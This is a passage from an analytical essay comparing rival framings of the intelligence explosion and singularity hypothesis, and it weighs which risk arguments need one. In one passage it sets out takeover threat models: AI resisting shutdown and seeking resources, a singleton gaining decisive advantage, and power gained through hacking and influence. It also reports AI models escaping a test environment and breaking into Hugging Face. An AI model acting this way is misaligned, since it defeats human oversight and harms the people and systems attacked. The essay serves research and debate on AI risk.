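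Drexler's account matters more for safety than for growth. Jones's equation includes only total research effort, so growth in it is the same whether one agent or a thousand services supply that effort. But people can inspect and stop a narrow service more easily than an agent that runs a whole project. Evidence that general agents do whole projects better than any combination of services would count against Drexler's picture. The evidence in 2026 was mixed, because people at Anthropic still directed the research, as Drexler would expect, but relied on general models for many different tasks.

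Forethought keeps the word "explosion" but divides it into three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves AI software. In the second, AI improves chip technology, so that each new chip does more. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories. Each loop is slower than the one before.

Governments can use the division to decide where to look for signs of an explosion. A software explosion could happen inside one company, and outsiders might see little of it. An explosion that depended on chip production would need mines, power stations and suppliers in many countries, which are difficult to hide. The division also prevents the common mistake of ruling out every kind of explosion if r is found to be below 1 for software. That finding would rule out self-sustaining acceleration from software alone, but the three loops reinforce one another and could still accelerate together.

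Naam sorts self-improvement into five types. In Type 1, AI makes human researchers more productive. Types 2 to 4 involve increasing autonomy, but with diminishing returns. Type 5 is a runaway loop to superintelligence. By September 2026 he saw real progress on Types 1 and 2, including powerful models that train and improve smaller ones. He saw no clear evidence of Type 3, despite strong claims from the Chinese company Alibaba, and certainly none of Type 4.

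Naam's scale is more informative than asking whether recursive self-improvement has begun, but it mixes two variables. The first four types describe how much AI does without people, and the fifth describes whether returns are high enough for a runaway. Progress could keep speeding up while people still directed all of it, and the scale has no obvious place for that.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, addressed the same subject in two posts in February 2026. He kept "recursive self-improvement" in the title but described the first post as thoughts on "the automation of AI research". *Monday AI Radar 12*, a weekly newsletter, quotes his claim that the major American AI companies "have begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering operations". It introduces his post with "The intelligence explosion has begun", on the grounds that AI is "meaningfully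 accelerating its own development".

Ball's phrase describes something an outsider with access could count. The newsletter's headline uses the name of a much stronger claim for the one that hardly anyone disputes. By the headline's standard, engineers' first use of computers to design computers would also count as an explosion.

### Keeping the strong claim

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson keep the traditional name in *Rebooting the singularity*. They define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that technology will progress rapidly for a period after AI systems can contribute to AI research, and distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the arguments for the weak version are much better and that it is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using data on machine learning and a new mathematical model of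 when strong growth would occur. Kirk-Giannini (2026) presented the same case in a lecture at Syracuse University in February.

The model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the research effort. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed this, arguing that copies of one system share the same blind spots and that asking five copies of ChatGPT for ideas does not produce ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of Ava, an imaginary researcher who is among the best at a leading company. Kirk-Giannini argued that copies of Ava could retrain and work on different problems, and might well achieve more than the same number of human hires, because the company would have to accept less and less able people.

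The commenter accepted that the first few copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected diminishing returns after that, and said a company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory". The extent of any diminishing returns could determine whether the loop accelerates. With r at 1.3, the loop's strength is above the threshold of 1 if every copy counts in full, but falls just below it if doubling the number of copies raises research effort by only 70%.

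The same commenter found that the draft gave r for linear programming as 1.51, while the original study gave 1.08. Kirk-Giannini agreed that two numbers needed correcting. Both 1.51 and 1.08 are above 1, but 1.08 leaves almost no room for losses of this kind.

The proposals differ in what would count against them:

| Proposal | Keeps | Discards | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Large effects over decades | A sudden break in history | AI spreading through high-risk work within a few years |
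| No single ladder (Riemer and Peter) | Progress at particular tasks | Machines "surpassing" people | One measure that predicts how both people and machines do at new tasks |
| Observable harms first (El Louadi) | Present harms | Self-improvement as a basis for policy | Sustained improvement that people do not drive |
| Steady progress is enough (Smith) | Superhuman AI within decades | The explosion as a guide to policy | Safety measures that work at a steady pace and fail when it accelerates |
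| AI services (Drexler) | Feedback in AI development | The single self-improving agent | General agents that outperform combined services |
| Three loops (Forethought) | The explosion | The idea that it is one process | All three loops together staying too weak |
| Five types (Naam) | Growing autonomy | An automatic step from autonomy to runaway | Self-sustaining acceleration without a conceptual breakthrough |
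| Weak and strong versions (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson) | Both claims and the name | Reliance on the strong one alone | Automated research that barely changes the pace |

### The charge of retreat

The podcast Into AI Safety advertised its interview with Thorstad as explaining "why people keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". The charge would be serious if defenders used the strong claim to attract attention and money, then defended only the weak one. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable giving from global health and development towards preventing AI catastrophes.

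Some weaker versions are much older than Thorstad's criticism. In 2010 Chalmers introduced the explosion as "one view" of what would follow human-level machines, and his preferred definition did not require infinite growth. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) doubted runaway growth. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that a singularity might not happen, though he leaned towards thinking it would. He also noted that Walsh did not deny that AI would become superhuman. Both sides therefore already separated superhuman AI from runaway growth.

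Other defenders began with far bolder claims. In 2001 Yudkowsky called reaching the Singularity as fast as possible the "Interim Meaning of Life", because he expected it to solve many of the world's problems. In 2014 Bostrom thought it highly likely that the rise to superintelligence would take between minutes and a few years. The usual arguments of 2026 are more modest, but much of the difference comes from different people making different claims, rather than from defenders retreating.

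In response to recent criticism by philosophers, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme takeoff scenarios are "highly improbable", but argues that recursive self-improvement could still bring "safety-relevant changes" in AI systems' abilities within a short time. The concession is a reasonable response to good objections, and it means that Thorstad has largely won his argument about the most extreme version of the hypothesis.

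The remaining claim is hard to test because almost any new model could satisfy it. Evidence can count against a weaker claim only if the claim specifies how large the change will be and over what period. Forethought specifies both in its estimate that automation would probably compress three years of progress into one. The charge also doesn't fit Kirk-Giannini and Davidson well, because they defend the strong version too.

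Retreating to the weaker claim would still be misleading if defenders kept conclusions that only the strong claim supports. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson call the weak version nearly as worrying as the strong one, but whether this is justified depends on what the arguments about risk require.

### Which arguments about risk need an explosion

Thorstad sets out the best-known argument, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed. In it, an explosion produces superintelligence so quickly that the first project to reach it gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. The superintelligence becomes what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single power that makes the decisions for the whole world. Two further premises are that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. The conclusion is that catastrophe may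 follow unless people prevent it.

Only the first part of this argument needs an explosion. Thorstad welcomes attempts to do without one, but says their proponents face three difficulties. They have to explain how one system could gain so much control when rivals and governments have time to react. They also have to show that a less powerful system could still cause a catastrophe and, if the danger is further away, why people should act on it now.

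The speed of growth matters to the first hurdle because accelerating growth can turn a small lead into a large one. If two companies follow the same path three months apart and AI efficiency doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always 1.4 times as efficient as the other's. If instead the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last, the leader's AI is 3.5 times as efficient after 24 months, 8.6 times after 27 and 74 times after 29.

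A temporary burst can have a similar effect. If progress becomes ten times faster, three months of it contain five doublings, so the leader is 32 times ahead when the second company's burst begins. That lead would shrink once the leader's burst ended and the follower caught up, so the leader would have only a few months to use it. At twice the old pace, three months would contain only one doubling. So the argument for a singleton does not strictly require self-sustaining acceleration, but it does require a far faster pace than METR found at Anthropic.

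On the second hurdle, Thorstad discusses an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI systems rely on abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad replies that these abilities would have to be enough to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that. Most harms worth preventing do not meet this standard. The hurdle is also easier to clear if Smith is right, because steady progress would eventually produce systems as powerful as those Bostrom imagined.

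The third hurdle is about timing. Thorstad warns that safety methods for today's AI may be useless for later kinds, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of the past would be little use for neural networks. Later generations of people may also be richer and better informed. These are good reasons to wait if dangerous systems are fifty years away, but poor ones if they are five years away, whether an explosion or steady progress produces them.

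Many other risks require only capable systems. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face without any self-improvement. Riemer and Peter call the break-in a gross failure of security governance and want stronger safeguards, although they reject the whole idea of a singularity. The harms El Louadi lists could also occur without an explosion. Faster progress would make these problems more urgent by leaving less time for testing and regulation, which is the best support for Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's view of the weak version.

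Some policies lose importance if the strong claim fails. Thorstad gives the example of windfall clauses, under which AI companies promise to share profits above a certain level. If an explosion were about to give a few firms most of the world economy, these clauses would be among the most important policies anywhere. With slower growth, they remain useful but are less urgent. He also mentions people who consider having their brains scanned or frozen in the hope that later technology will revive them as software. This makes more sense if they expect a benevolent singularity soon, because a long wait gives the company storing the brain more time to go out of business.

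*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) argues that the barriers to an explosion through better algorithms are prohibitively high. It suggests that if data and hardware set the limit instead, AI researchers may not be the people best placed to reduce the danger. Attention would then move to whoever controls chips and data. The claim about algorithms is too confident, given how many estimates of r for software are above 1, but limits on chips would slow progress whether algorithms or hardware drove it.

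### One doubled pace in different vocabularies

*Predicting Long-Term Technological Change* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes the world, not about the technology itself. Anthropic's record is a good test of that view. METR estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI caused most of the speed-up, but people still directed the work. According to Naam, a chart Anthropic had published by September showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none entirely alone.

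The same facts fit each vocabulary:

| Vocabulary | Description |
|---|---|
| Altman | The Singularity is here |
| *Monday AI Radar 12* | The intelligence explosion has begun |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | A software company has adopted a powerful tool earlier than most firms will |
| Riemer and Peter | People are using AI to build AI, and no machine is improving itself |
| Smith | AI is improving very fast, and an explosion would add little to that |
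| Drexler | AI services are speeding up the development of AI |
| Forethought | The software loop is running, at an unknown strength |
| Naam | Type 1 self-improvement, with some Type 2 |
| Kirk-Giannini and Davidson | The weak version looks more likely, and the strong one is still open |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI has raised research productivity, but perhaps not enough for self-sustaining acceleration |

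Fisher and Severini are right about most of these differences. None of the descriptions contradicts METR's estimate, but new evidence would change only some of them. Suppose Anthropic's pace doubled again in 2027 while its staff and chips stayed the same and people still directed the research. Altman's description would not change, and Naam's scale would still show Type 1 and Type 2. Forethought would have to raise its estimate of the software loop, and Cunningham and colleagues would have strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. If the pace fell back to its old level instead, those last two descriptions would also change. As long as AI still gave researchers some help, though, the newsletter could keep saying that the explosion had begun.
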